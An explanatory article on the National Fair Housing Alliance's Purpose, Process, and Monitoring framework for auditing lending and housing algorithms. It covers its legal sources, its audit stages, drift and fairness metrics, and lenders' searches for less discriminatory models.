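# The National Fair Housing Alliance's Purpose, Process, and Monitoring framework for auditing algorithms

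## What the framework is and the law behind it

Purpose, Process, and Monitoring (PPM) is a framework for auditing the algorithms that lenders, insurers, landlords and advertisers use to make decisions about people. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organization, published it on February 17, 2022. An algorithmic audit is a structured review of a model's goals, data, design, results and use, and PPM is a ten-page outline for conducting one. The Purpose stage covers choices made before building the model, Process covers building and testing it, and Monitoring covers its use in decisions about real applicants. The framework is voluntary, though much of its vocabulary comes from civil rights law and bank regulation.

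### NFHA and its aims

NFHA works only on discrimination in housing and lending. When the framework launched, NFHA was also the trade association for more than 170 fair housing and justice organizations, according to its press release (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2022). Michael Akinwumi, its chief tech equity officer, wrote the framework with Lisa Rice, its president and chief executive, and Snigdha Sharma, a tech equity analyst. The organization had begun working on algorithms through advocacy and litigation as well as data science. It had settled with Facebook in 2019 over housing ads, and Rice had co-written a 2013 law review article on credit scoring and communities of color.

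In *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring*, Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma (2022) give six examples of the systems their framework covers: credit scoring, insurance scoring, automated underwriting (software that decides or recommends whether to make a loan), risk-based pricing (which ties a borrower's interest rate to predicted risk), digital advertising and tenant screening. Their framework applies to ordinary regression models as well as machine learning. They wrote for regulators, businesses, civil rights groups and researchers, and a month after publication they held a public briefing that began with the basics of AI.

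Akinwumi and colleagues propose a new framework because, they write, traditional fair lending analysis often had a "narrow focus on individual model inputs and statistical outputs." An examiner using that approach would check the model's variables for race, sex or an obvious stand-in, then compare approval rates between groups. Neither check would show that the lender had tuned its model to maximize interest earned rather than to minimize defaults, or that today's applicants no longer resemble the people in the data used to develop the model. Akinwumi and colleagues call their own approach "holistic and system oriented," but they give their criticism of the older one a single sentence, with no example of an examination that went wrong because of its narrow focus. Regulators had already expected banks to review models from design through use since 2011. The framework's larger change was to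 make harm to consumers, and discrimination in particular, the main object of that review.

NFHA was inconsistent about how much it claimed for PPM. Early in the executive summary, it writes that PPM "represents the gold standard for auditing algorithmic systems," but by the end it hopes PPM "will become the gold standard." The press release has the same inconsistency. Its subtitle says PPM "establishes" the standard, while Rice, quoted below, hopes it will become the standard. Only the hope was defensible at publication, since neither document reports a completed audit or a comparison with another method.

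### What the authors took from earlier work

Akinwumi and colleagues built on three existing documents, none of them written by a civil rights organization. The most similar to PPM is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The two agencies defined model risk as the harm that can follow when a bank acts on "incorrect or misused model outputs and reports." A model can contain errors, or a sound model can be used for something it wasn't designed to do. The agencies listed financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as consequences, but not harm to borrowers whom the bank wrongly turned away. Akinwumi and colleagues keep this definition almost unchanged and add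 consumer risk, the potential for an algorithm-based product or service to harm a consumer.

Akinwumi and colleagues also borrowed "effective challenge," the Federal Reserve and OCC's term for critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes." PPM describes the auditor's job in nearly the same words, except that the auditor is to "produce appropriate recommendations." The difference matters because the agencies held that challenge works only when the challengers have incentives, competence and influence, by which they meant the standing to see that somebody fixes the problem. A bank can give that standing to its own validation team, but Akinwumi and colleagues do not explain where an outside auditor would get it.

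SR 11-7, which PPM cites, is no longer in force. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) superseded it. The same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's version, along with a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also joined, still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, so the structure that NFHA borrowed survives. But banks are under less pressure to follow it. The agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance, and they expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It still covers conventional credit scoring models at large banks, but it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), for which the OCC (2026) published a separate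 framework for examiners in November.

PPM takes its account of where bias enters an AI system from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) divided the life of an AI system into three stages: pre-design, design and development, and deployment. They argued that some flaws call for "rejection of the system" rather than mitigation, and PPM likewise allows that some systems should never go into production. Both documents also recommend diverse teams because people with different experience notice different harms.

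Akinwumi and colleagues also credit the NIST draft with procedures for extracting audit evidence. That seems generous, since the draft mostly offers a discussion of risks, some recommended practices and a real case at each stage, and Schwartz and colleagues called the approach a starting point for feedback. The framework is based on the draft because NIST published the final version, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues' *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), about a month after PPM appeared.

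The remaining source is the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), a sequence for running a data project that a group of European and American companies developed in the late 1990s. IBM's *Mining data in SPSS Modeler* describes the first phase, business understanding, as meeting with stakeholders and learning as much as possible about the business goals. Data understanding, data preparation, modeling, evaluation and deployment follow, though teams usually do some moving back and forth between phases. CRISP-DM was designed for people who build models, and NFHA adapted it for auditors, who can ask for the team's reasons at each point where it makes a decision.

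The table pairs the framework's stages with the phases of CRISP-DM. Akinwumi and colleagues themselves match Purpose to the first two phases, but the other pairings are approximate.

| PPM | CRISP-DM | NIST draft | 2011 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Business understanding, data understanding | Pre-design | Statement of purpose |
| Process | Data preparation, modeling, evaluation | Design and development | Development, testing and validation |
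| Monitoring | Deployment | Deployment | Monitoring of model performance |

### The two statutes

An auditor in housing and lending needs two federal laws for a legal test of discrimination, because none of these three sources supplies one. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies to the sale, rental and financing of housing. The legal blog Financial Services Perspectives lists its protected classes, the traits on which the law forbids discrimination, as race or color, religion, sex, national origin, familial status and disability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applies to credit of every kind. It covers the same classes except familial status and disability, and adds marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of certain consumer credit rights.

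The groups an auditor has to examine therefore depend on which statute applies. A mortgage model falls under both statutes, a car loan model under the credit statute alone, and a tenant screening tool usually under the housing statute alone. PPM tells auditors to check how well the data represent people by "race, sex, and age where applicable." The qualifier "where applicable" matters because age is a protected trait in federal credit law but not in the Fair Housing Act. State law may add other groups.

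### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, gives the clear example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. The equivalent in lending would be a model that takes an applicant's sex as an input and lowers women's scores. A lender can also commit disparate treatment by deliberately choosing a proxy, a variable correlated closely enough with the trait to stand in for it.

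Schwartz and colleagues point out that even after the trait is deleted from the data, a system can still infer it from other information, such as browsing history, without anyone intending the result. This kind of case falls under disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected class from a practice that looks neutral. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the Fair Housing Act, set out a three-step test for disparate impact in a 2013 rule. The burden of proof passes back and forth between the person challenging the practice and the business defending it.

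Suppose a mortgage lender refuses to make any loan below a fixed minimum. The rule applies to everyone, but homes in the city's Black neighborhoods sell for less, in part because banks once refused to lend there, so Black applicants more often need a loan below the minimum.

1. **A disparity caused by a practice.** The challenger has to show that the minimum itself shuts out Black applicants disproportionately. An unexplained gap in the lender's overall approvals would not do. In *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, the justices required a strong causal connection between policy and effect, as Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains. If most of the rejected applicants had failed for some other reason, such as incomplete paperwork, the case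 against the minimum would collapse here.
2. **A business justification.** The lender now has to show that the minimum serves a substantial, legitimate interest that has nothing to do with race. It might answer that a small loan costs about as much to process as a large one and earns much less, so that small loans lose money.
3. **A less discriminatory alternative.** Even if that answer is sound, the challenger can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with less harm. A modest flat fee on small loans might cover the processing cost and let the lender drop the minimum.

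The same reasoning applies to algorithms. The challenged practice may be one variable, a cutoff score or the whole model, and the alternative may be a different model. No step depends on intent, so the doctrine is especially important for software that nobody designed to discriminate.

Disparate impact had a different legal basis under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that Regulation B, which implements the act, had contained an "effects test" since 1977. The regulation's drafters relied on the act's legislative history. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact under the act, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), and HUD (2026) has proposed to remove its own disparate impact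 regulations.

### "Less" and "least"

The third step of the test reappears in PPM in two versions. In the executive summary, Akinwumi and colleagues have the auditor evaluate information about searches for "Less Discriminatory Alternatives (LDAs)." In the section on model assessment, they have the auditor ask for evidence that the lender chose "the least discriminatory alternative (LDA) that meets the design objective." They use the same abbreviation for both and do not mention the change from "less" to "least."

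Showing that a model is the least discriminatory option is much harder than showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A challenger can show that an alternative exists by producing one model that does the job with a smaller disparity. But a lender claiming to have the least discriminatory model has to rule out every other model that would do the job, including those nobody has built. Suppose a lender trains forty versions of an underwriting model, discards those that miss its accuracy target, and keeps the remaining version with the smallest gap in approvals. The lender can prove that this version is less discriminatory than the others that met the target, but not that a forty-first version, with different variables or better data, would not have done better.

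The "least" wording also shifts the burden to the lender, who must account for the absence of a less discriminatory alternative. At the third step of HUD's test, by contrast, a challenger who finds no alternative loses. Strictly speaking, the two standards are equivalent, since a model is the least discriminatory exactly when no less discriminatory one exists, but who has to search matters a great deal. The phrase "any information showing" may soften the demand. On a charitable reading, the auditor is asking for a record of a serious search, not proof that no alternative exists.

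That reading still leaves two questions open. The model with the smallest gap between Black and white applicants may not have the smallest gap between women and men, and Akinwumi and colleagues give no rule for choosing between two such models. They also tie the comparison to the "design objective," which the lender writes. If a lender sets its objective at the highest accuracy it can reach, only one model may meet it, and that model will be the least discriminatory alternative by default.

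## Running the audit, from the business problem to the model in use

A hypothetical mortgage lender wants software to decide who gets a loan. It has records of 20,000 past loans, 600 of which ended in default, and plans to train a model that scores each applicant's likelihood of repayment. The lender will approve applicants who score above a cutoff and turn down the rest. An auditor using PPM would ideally start before the lender has built anything. An auditor who arrives later has to reconstruct the early decisions from whatever records the lender kept.

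### Purpose: what the lender wants from the model

Akinwumi and colleagues begin by asking whose interests the project serves (consumers', shareholders' or executives') and how the lender measures them. The auditor can look for answers in the project proposal, the minutes of the meeting that approved it and the targets that determine managers' bonuses. It would be a bad sign if the lender had forecast its own gains precisely but given applicants' interests only one sentence about expanding access to credit.

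The auditor then asks what the model optimizes. It might minimize defaults, maximize interest or maximize profit, and these goals can lead to different decisions about the same people. Suppose two applicants each want $200,000. The first would pay 6% interest and has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, while the second would pay 8% and has an 8% chance. If a borrower who defaults pays no interest, the lender can expect $11,880 in interest from the first applicant and $14,720 from the second, so a model that maximizes interest ranks the second higher. But if each default also costs the lender $60,000, the expected profit is $11,280 on the first loan and $9,920 on the second, so a model that maximizes profit ranks the first higher, as does one that minimizes defaults. All three models could use identical variables and fit the same description in a business plan, so the auditor needs to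 see the formula that the software maximizes or minimizes in training.

In *A Conceptual Introduction to Machine Learning*, presented at NFHA's public briefing on the framework, Saleh (2022) compared a model with one target to a self-driving car whose only goal is to get from one point to another, regardless of safety. Saleh proposed giving lending models fairness as a second target. FairPlay, the company Saleh founded, sells software for this purpose.

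The lender should also choose its performance metrics, fairness metrics and cutoff score at this stage. If it waits until the results are in, it can pick whichever measure makes the model look best. The auditor should request a dated document that records these choices and shows the pass rate for each group at the proposed cutoff and at several scores above and below it. Overall accuracy would be a bad performance metric because only 3% of the past loans defaulted. A model that predicted repayment for everybody would be 97% accurate but wouldn't identify any of the defaults.

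Another Purpose question is whether the data capture the business problem. If the lender wants to predict repayment, its label (the outcome the model learns to predict) should record whether borrowers repaid. If it instead used its underwriters' past approvals as the label, the model would learn to imitate their decisions, including any prejudice in them.

The audit might end here, since PPM allows for rejecting a system outright. A lender might, for example, want a model that finds homeowners in financial trouble so that it can sell them high-fee refinancing. Better data would only make that model more harmful. But the framework has no test for when a harm is too great, and it doesn't specify who has the authority to stop the project.

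### Process: how the team built it

The Process stage starts with the staff. Under PPM, the teams that set objectives, build the model and monitor it should be diverse, and the lender should train them in fair lending, privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. An auditor can easily check training by requesting a list of who made each major decision, with their training records. It would be a bad sign if the only person who knew fair lending law joined after the team had chosen the model. Diversity is harder to audit. Akinwumi and colleagues want the race, ethnicity and sex of staff "acknowledged and accounted for," but they do not explain how to collect this data or how much diversity is enough. An employer that assigned people to projects by race could also face a discrimination claim. An auditor would probably learn more from a record of who objected to what, and how the team responded,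 than from the team's demographics.

**Data assessment** covers the features, or inputs, that the team considered. The auditor asks how the team selected them, which other methods it considered, and why it rejected those methods. Saying that software selected the features is a poor answer because somebody chose the software and the list of candidates.

The auditor also reviews a data imbalance report, which breaks down each feature by the label and by protected class. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 20,000 loans went to Black borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted. The model can learn about defaults among Black borrowers from only those 40 cases. If the lender sets aside a fifth of its data for testing, about eight of the 40 will be in the test set. Missing one of the eight would lower the share of these defaults the model catches by 12.5 percentage points, so a fairness figure based on them would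 not be very reliable.

A missingness report shows which fields are blank, and for whom. For example, rental history might be missing for 10% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. If the team dropped incomplete records, it would discard Black applicants at three times the rate of white applicants. A single missing-data rate for the whole file would hide this disparity. However, PPM requires these breakdowns only for "available" protected class data, so a lender with no records of race could submit a report without the racial breakdown, its most important part.

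Akinwumi and colleagues have the auditor run the same reports on the training and test data to check that the two are similar. That check is useful, but it can miss a bias that both datasets share. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that lenders observe repayment only for people they accepted, so both datasets leave out everyone the lender turned down. Accepted applicants looked least risky to begin with, so a test on them will overstate how well the model performs on all who apply. Kozodoi and colleagues had unusual data from a microlender that had approved some loans at random. They found that guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid, and training on the guesses, improved models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation helped more. An auditor should therefore ask how the lender estimated performance for people it used to reject, because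 a match between training and test data doesn't show this.

**Model assessment** covers proxy tests, fairness constraints and the search for less discriminatory alternatives, as well as the training algorithm, its settings and the criteria for choosing among candidate models. The auditor should be suspicious of criteria the team wrote after seeing the candidates' results.

In the **outcome assessment**, the auditor compares the final model with the goals and metrics from the Purpose stage. A model that catches 80% of defaults in the training data but only 55% in the test data is overfitted, meaning it has partly memorized the training examples. The auditor also reviews two kinds of sensitivity analysis. A local analysis changes one applicant's details slightly, such as by adding $50 to monthly debts, to see whether the decision flips. A global analysis varies the inputs across their whole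 range to find which ones most affect scores overall. The lender should also have examined market conditions that could strain the model. If all the data come from years of rising house prices, the lender knows little about how the model will perform when prices fall.

Akinwumi and colleagues suggest that the auditor focus on explanations for applicants in the top and bottom tenths of predicted scores, and include every racial group in the sample if race is the concern. They cite two definitions of explainability: how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, and how consistently a person can predict the model's result. An auditor could test the second by having loan officers read some explanations and then predict the model's decisions on new cases. Doing no better than chance would be a bad result, as would two standard explanation techniques giving different main reasons for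 the same denial. Federal credit law also requires lenders to give accurate and specific reasons for turning someone down, according to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*.

The top and bottom tenths are an odd place to concentrate, though, because applicants at the extremes mostly have obvious reasons for their scores. If the lender rejects the lowest-scoring quarter of applicants, the closest decisions are in the third tenth from the bottom. An auditor who samples only the top and bottom tenths will miss the people for whom a small error would change the lender's decision.

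The last element of Process is a document setting out the model's uses and limits. The lender in this example should record which loans it developed the model on, say 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, and what it assumed about incomes and house prices. "No known limitations" is a bad answer for any model. It is also a bad sign if another department has begun using the scores for home equity loans without new tests.

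### Monitoring: whether the model still fits

Once the model is making real decisions, the auditor compares production data with development data. Akinwumi and colleagues list comparisons of missing data, the method for filling in missing values (imputation), the distribution of each feature, the distribution of predictions, and the performance and fairness metrics. The auditor can make most of these comparisons within weeks, which matters because mortgage defaults can take years to appear.

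Imputation is the simplest to check and among the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the development team replaced missing rental histories with the median, but the production software replaces them with zero. Applicants without a recorded history, who in this example are disproportionately Black, would then look as if they had never paid rent.

For missing data, PPM warns of a "statistically significant difference" between the two stages, but significance depends heavily on sample size. With 100,000 applications at each stage, a rise in missing values from 5.0% to 5.2% is significant at the usual 5% level, though it may have no practical effect. With only 100 at each stage, even a rise from 5% to 10% is not significant. The auditor therefore needs to consider the size of the change and whom it affects.

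For distributions, Akinwumi and colleagues mention the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the production data have moved from the development data:

PSI = Σ(p − q) · ln(p/q)

Here q is the share of development cases in a band, p is the share of production cases in the same band, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender divides its development scores into four equal bands, and a year later more applicants have low scores.

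| Score band | Development (q) | Production (p) | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.0336 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.0091 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.0112 |
| Highest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.0511 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.105** |

If the lender rejects the lowest band, its approval rate has dropped from 75% to 65%. The PSI alone would not reveal this, because it would still be 0.105 if the shares had moved in the opposite direction, with 35% in the highest band and 15% in the lowest.

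PPM sets no cutoff for the index. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary cutoffs to a 1994 book by Lewis. Under them, the lender need do nothing if the index is below 0.10, should investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. The example's index falls just inside the middle range, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes as indicating only a small change in the population.

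Potgieter and colleagues call these cutoffs arbitrary because they ignore sample size. In their simulations with 50 borrowers and ten bands, the PSI reached 0.25 about 24% of the time when the population had not changed. With 500 borrowers and a real shift of 0.1, it almost never reached 0.25. The false alarms are the more serious finding, since under Lewis's scheme a shift of 0.1 is supposed to prompt an investigation rather than a rebuild.

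Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, recommend putting a margin of error on the index and treating an alert as a hypothesis. In their sample of loan applications, the PSI for the number of credit inquiries spiked in April 2020, when lockdowns cut one week's volume to 82 applications. A smaller rise that began in May persisted, and they judged only the second to be real drift. In the mortgage example, production shares from 400 applications would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.17, compared with 0.10 to 0.11 from 40,000. (Burakov and Sudjianto's formula gives a band about half as wide, because it allows for chance in the logarithms but not in the differences between shares.)

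The PSI can also be low even when scores change a lot for a minority. If Black applicants are a tenth of the pool and only their scores shift as in the table, the PSI for the whole pool is about 0.001. Comparing fairness metrics by group is therefore essential, and it would help auditors to request the PSI by group too.

The auditor uses these comparisons to advise whether the lender should retrain, patch or retire the model. PPM has no rule for choosing, but the cause of the change is a reasonable guide. The lender should patch the imputation error, since retraining would leave the faulty software in place. If higher interest rates have changed who applies, the lender probably needs to retrain on newer loans. If the model keeps producing the same unjustified disparity after each repair, the lender should retire it.

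### The three defenses

Akinwumi and colleagues also have the auditor review three "lines" of defense:

- **Against drift.** The model should keep performing when production data differ from training data. The auditor can request tests on later loans or on deliberately altered data.
- **Against privacy attacks.** The lender should use techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the model.
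- **For lasting fairness.** Fairness metrics and explanations should stay close to their original values throughout the model's life. The auditor can ask for both at regular intervals since launch.

The framework places these under protection from "confidentiality and integrity attacks," but none directly addresses integrity. An attacker could compromise integrity by slipping false records into the training data or crafting an application to fool the model. Best Law Firms reports that Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, names both threats in its AI rules, so that report is a useful supplement to PPM here.

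The privacy defense rests partly on a mistaken example. A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. In a footnote, Akinwumi and colleagues imagine an attacker who is 95% sure that a person's record was used to train an underwriting model. They conclude that the attacker has "95% belief" that the person belongs to, say, the "deny" group.

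That follows only if every applicant in the training data had been denied. Suppose denied applicants made up a fifth of the records. The chance that this person was in the data and had been denied would then be 95% of 20%, or 19%. Even if everyone outside the data had been denied, the remaining 5% would raise the chance of denial only to 24%. Lenders usually train repayment models on loans they made, so being in the data would more often suggest that the person had been approved.

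Learning that someone's record was in a model's training data reveals something sensitive when everyone in the data shares a sensitive trait. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, give the example of a model trained only on records of patients with HIV. An attacker learns much less when the records differ. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) describes an attacker who finds several records matching what she knows about a man. If the records list clearly different incomes, she cannot tell which income is his.

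It is also difficult for an attacker to be 95% sure that a person was in the training data. If one in ten of the people checked was in it, the attack must flag members at 171 times the rate at which it flags nonmembers, by the formula that Jebreel and colleagues use. They conclude that such attacks are a weak threat to realistic models that do not overfit, and that strong defenses can reduce accuracy for little benefit. Their standard is strict because they look for near-certain disclosure, and a person might reasonably object to a well-informed guess. Still, an auditor should ask how much a privacy protection would reduce the accuracy of the lender's model before counting its absence as a failure.

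### What the framework leaves out

Akinwumi and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any test, including the population stability index (PSI), so two auditors could examine the same mortgage model and reach opposite conclusions. They also set no rules for the auditor's independence, access to the lender's data and code, or publication of the results.

There are good reasons to leave out numerical limits. PPM covers housing ads and tenant screening as well as loans, and one limit would probably not suit them all. A rule of thumb can also become a standard without much statistical basis, as happened with the PSI. A lender that knows the limit can tune its model to barely meet it. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance similarly sets no prescriptive requirements, because practices that work at one bank may be inappropriate at another.

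But the Federal Reserve can still act against a bank that breaks the law or runs its models unsafely. An auditor using PPM has no such power, and a lender that sets its own thresholds can choose ones it expects to meet. A workable compromise would let each lender choose its thresholds but require it to write them down, with reasons, before testing. PPM does part of this, since the auditor asks about metrics at the Purpose stage but doesn't ask what result would count as failure.

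Flexibility is a much weaker defense of the other omissions. Whatever the model, an auditor the lender can dismiss has a reason to be lenient, and one who cannot see the data has to take the lender's word. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution made this point at NFHA's own briefing, calling in the slides for audits to be "independent and adversarial," with extensive access to data and algorithms, and concluding that this would often mean government action. Engler also said that financial audits work partly because auditors are legally liable for fraud and a regulator oversees them.

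Access is a particular problem when the lender bought its model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods even from the banks that use their products. But Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires lenders that sell it mortgages to disclose on request what AI they use, why, and with what safeguards. Freddie Mac also requires internal and external audits, according to the law firm Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, but these are based on two information security standards and cannot replace a fairness audit. Neither company's right to information extends to civil rights groups that want to examine a lender's model.

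Publishing a full audit report could expose trade secrets or borrowers' data. A summary of the tests, results and unresolved problems would avoid most of that risk, but the Purpose, Process, and Monitoring (PPM) framework does not require even a summary. There is also no completed audit to imitate. In December 2025, the National Fair Housing Alliance's PPM page offered only the 2022 document and the briefing materials. An auditor can learn from them which questions to ask, but not how much evidence is enough to pass a model or what a failed audit looks like.

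## Testing for disparate impact and searching for a less discriminatory model

PPM's lack of a passing mark matters most in its model assessment, where the auditor must judge whether the lender could have used a fairer model. The auditor reviews proxy tests, selection criteria and any fairness constraints, which are limits on the disparity between groups. A lender can apply these limits to the data, the training process or the finished scores. Akinwumi and colleagues don't say which disparity to measure, or how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce it.

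### Measuring the disparity

Lenders often start with the adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the AIR is 0.67. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.80 is a warning sign.

National Mortgage Professional's *FairPlay Study Ranks Fairest Lenders & Metro Areas In U.S.* calls a ratio of approval rates below 0.80 "a statistically significant disparity," which is wrong because significance depends on the number of applicants. With 30 applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.67 could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each, approval rates of 59% and 57% differ significantly, though the ratio is 0.97.

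To calculate an AIR by race, a lender has to know or estimate each applicant's race. Mortgage applicants can report theirs, but for other loans lenders usually estimate it by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and addresses. Suppose, for simplicity, that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and that the applicant's neighborhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The odds that the applicant is Black are then three to one, a probability of 75%. The lender can give this person a weight of 0.75 among Black applicants and 0.25 among white applicants.

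Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fair Lending Model* that lenders treat BISG as the industry standard, largely because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a paper on it in 2014. BISG also gives lenders an excuse not to ask borrowers about race, and it does not estimate traits such as disability.

### Choosing among three models

Suppose the mortgage lender has trained three models and tested them on the same applicants.

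| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | AIR | AUC | AUC lost, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.780 | – |
| B | 59% | 49% | 0.83 | 0.775 | 0.6% |
| C | 58% | 52% | 0.90 | 0.755 | 3.2% |

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks applicants by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a better score to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid than to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Model A's AUC of 0.78 means it ranks 78 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

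If the lender accepts no loss of AUC, only A qualifies. With a 2% tolerance, any model with an AUC of at least 0.764 qualifies, and the lender should choose B. With a 5% tolerance, the minimum falls to 0.741, and C is the least discriminatory model that qualifies. PPM sets no tolerance, so an auditor could accept any of the three as the less discriminatory alternative.

Model B would be the hardest to refuse. Compared with A, it approves 90 more of every 1,000 Black applicants and 10 fewer of every 1,000 white applicants, with a very small loss of AUC. Moving from B to C would lower AUC by four times as much as moving from A to B, and would add only 30 approvals per 1,000 Black applicants.

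An auditor also needs to know how the lender calculates the loss in performance, not only the percentage it tolerates, because the formula can change which model is chosen. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the lender could reasonably count only the part above 0.5. On that basis, C performs 9% worse than A, and a lender with a 5% tolerance would choose B.

### What lenders do

Black and colleagues provide the first empirical account of how lenders make these choices. They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organizations, recruiting them through their own contacts and referrals. They interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have made their own compliance work sound better than it was. The interviews took place before the CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact.

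Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a compliance team. These teams usually sort models by risk and most closely scrutinize those used to approve or price loans. To find proxies, they ask whether each variable has a sensible connection to creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected trait. Some keep red, yellow and green lists of variables.

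The riskiest models then get a disparate impact test. Many lenders use the AIR, but one compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. If the model doesn't widen the historical gap between groups, the lender considers it low risk. A model that exactly reproduces an old disparity could therefore pass this test.

When a test finds a problem, most lenders look for an alternative by dropping one variable at a time and retraining the model. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that this "tends to be as far as companies go." The method requires few resources and is easy to explain, but several interviewees thought it no longer worked for complex models. One likely reason is that a complex model can often infer the missing variable from the others, just as it can infer a protected trait that has been removed.

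A few firms search much more extensively. They train thousands of candidate models with different variables and settings, then choose the fairest one that performs within 1–2% of the best. In the example above, they would choose B. Other firms accept no loss in performance and would keep A. One vendor had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

Another vendor pointed out that a lender may let a model in use get 2.5% or even 5% worse before retraining it, yet consider the same loss unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. An auditor should ask why, since PPM's Monitoring stage already involves comparing a model's performance before and after launch. Most firms, though, had not set a tolerance for such a loss in advance. The fair lending and model risk teams debated it case by case, and business executives could reject a fairer model and accept the legal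 risk.

Fear of disparate treatment liability also restricts the search. Many in the industry believe that using race to make a model fairer could itself be illegal. Lenders have therefore often separated the people who build models from the people who test them for fairness. The builders can't see applicants' demographic data or, at some firms, the test results. One engineer described modelers who were told to change a model without being given the analysis that would have shown them how.

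Some lenders are loosening the separation between their modelers and demographic data. One gives its modelers an automated bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could effectively extract the demographic data. At another, lawyers were comfortable with training many models without demographic data and using that data only to choose among them. Black and colleagues disagree with the industry's view that newer methods amount to disparate treatment, but a lender's lawyers may still prefer a weak method that examiners have accepted to a better one that examiners haven't accepted.

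Those examiners were the main reason lenders did this work. Regulators could inspect a lender routinely, without waiting for a complaint, and interviewees worried more about inspections than lawsuits. Lenders also limited the work to what regulators paid attention to. They mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, and some put more effort into documents justifying a disparity than into reducing it. A lawyer at one bank said the bank often didn't test ordinary credit models at all. This is discouraging for a voluntary framework like PPM, because a lender that searches for less discriminatory models only to satisfy examiners has little reason to do so otherwise.

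### NFHA's own searches

NFHA has tested two ways of finding fairer models. It tested the first with FairPlay, as Merrill, Jones and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*. FairPlay built the models, while NFHA supplied the data and used PPM to review the code and documentation. This is a rare documented use of the framework, though NFHA was a partner in the project and not an independent auditor.

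Distribution matching changes what a model minimizes in training:

Total loss = prediction error + λ · (difference between the groups' score distributions)

The weight λ controls how much the second term matters. If two groups had identical distributions of scores, any cutoff would approve the same share of each, and the AIR would be 1. Many lenders avoid methods like this because they need data on race during training.

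Merrill and colleagues used about 3.2 million loans from 2010 to 2016 to predict which borrowers would fall 60 days behind within four years. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a later NFHA paper (Samad, Akinwumi et al., 2025), gives two inaccurate descriptions of the results: a 13% reduction in racial disparities in loan approvals and a 20% reduction in borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants.

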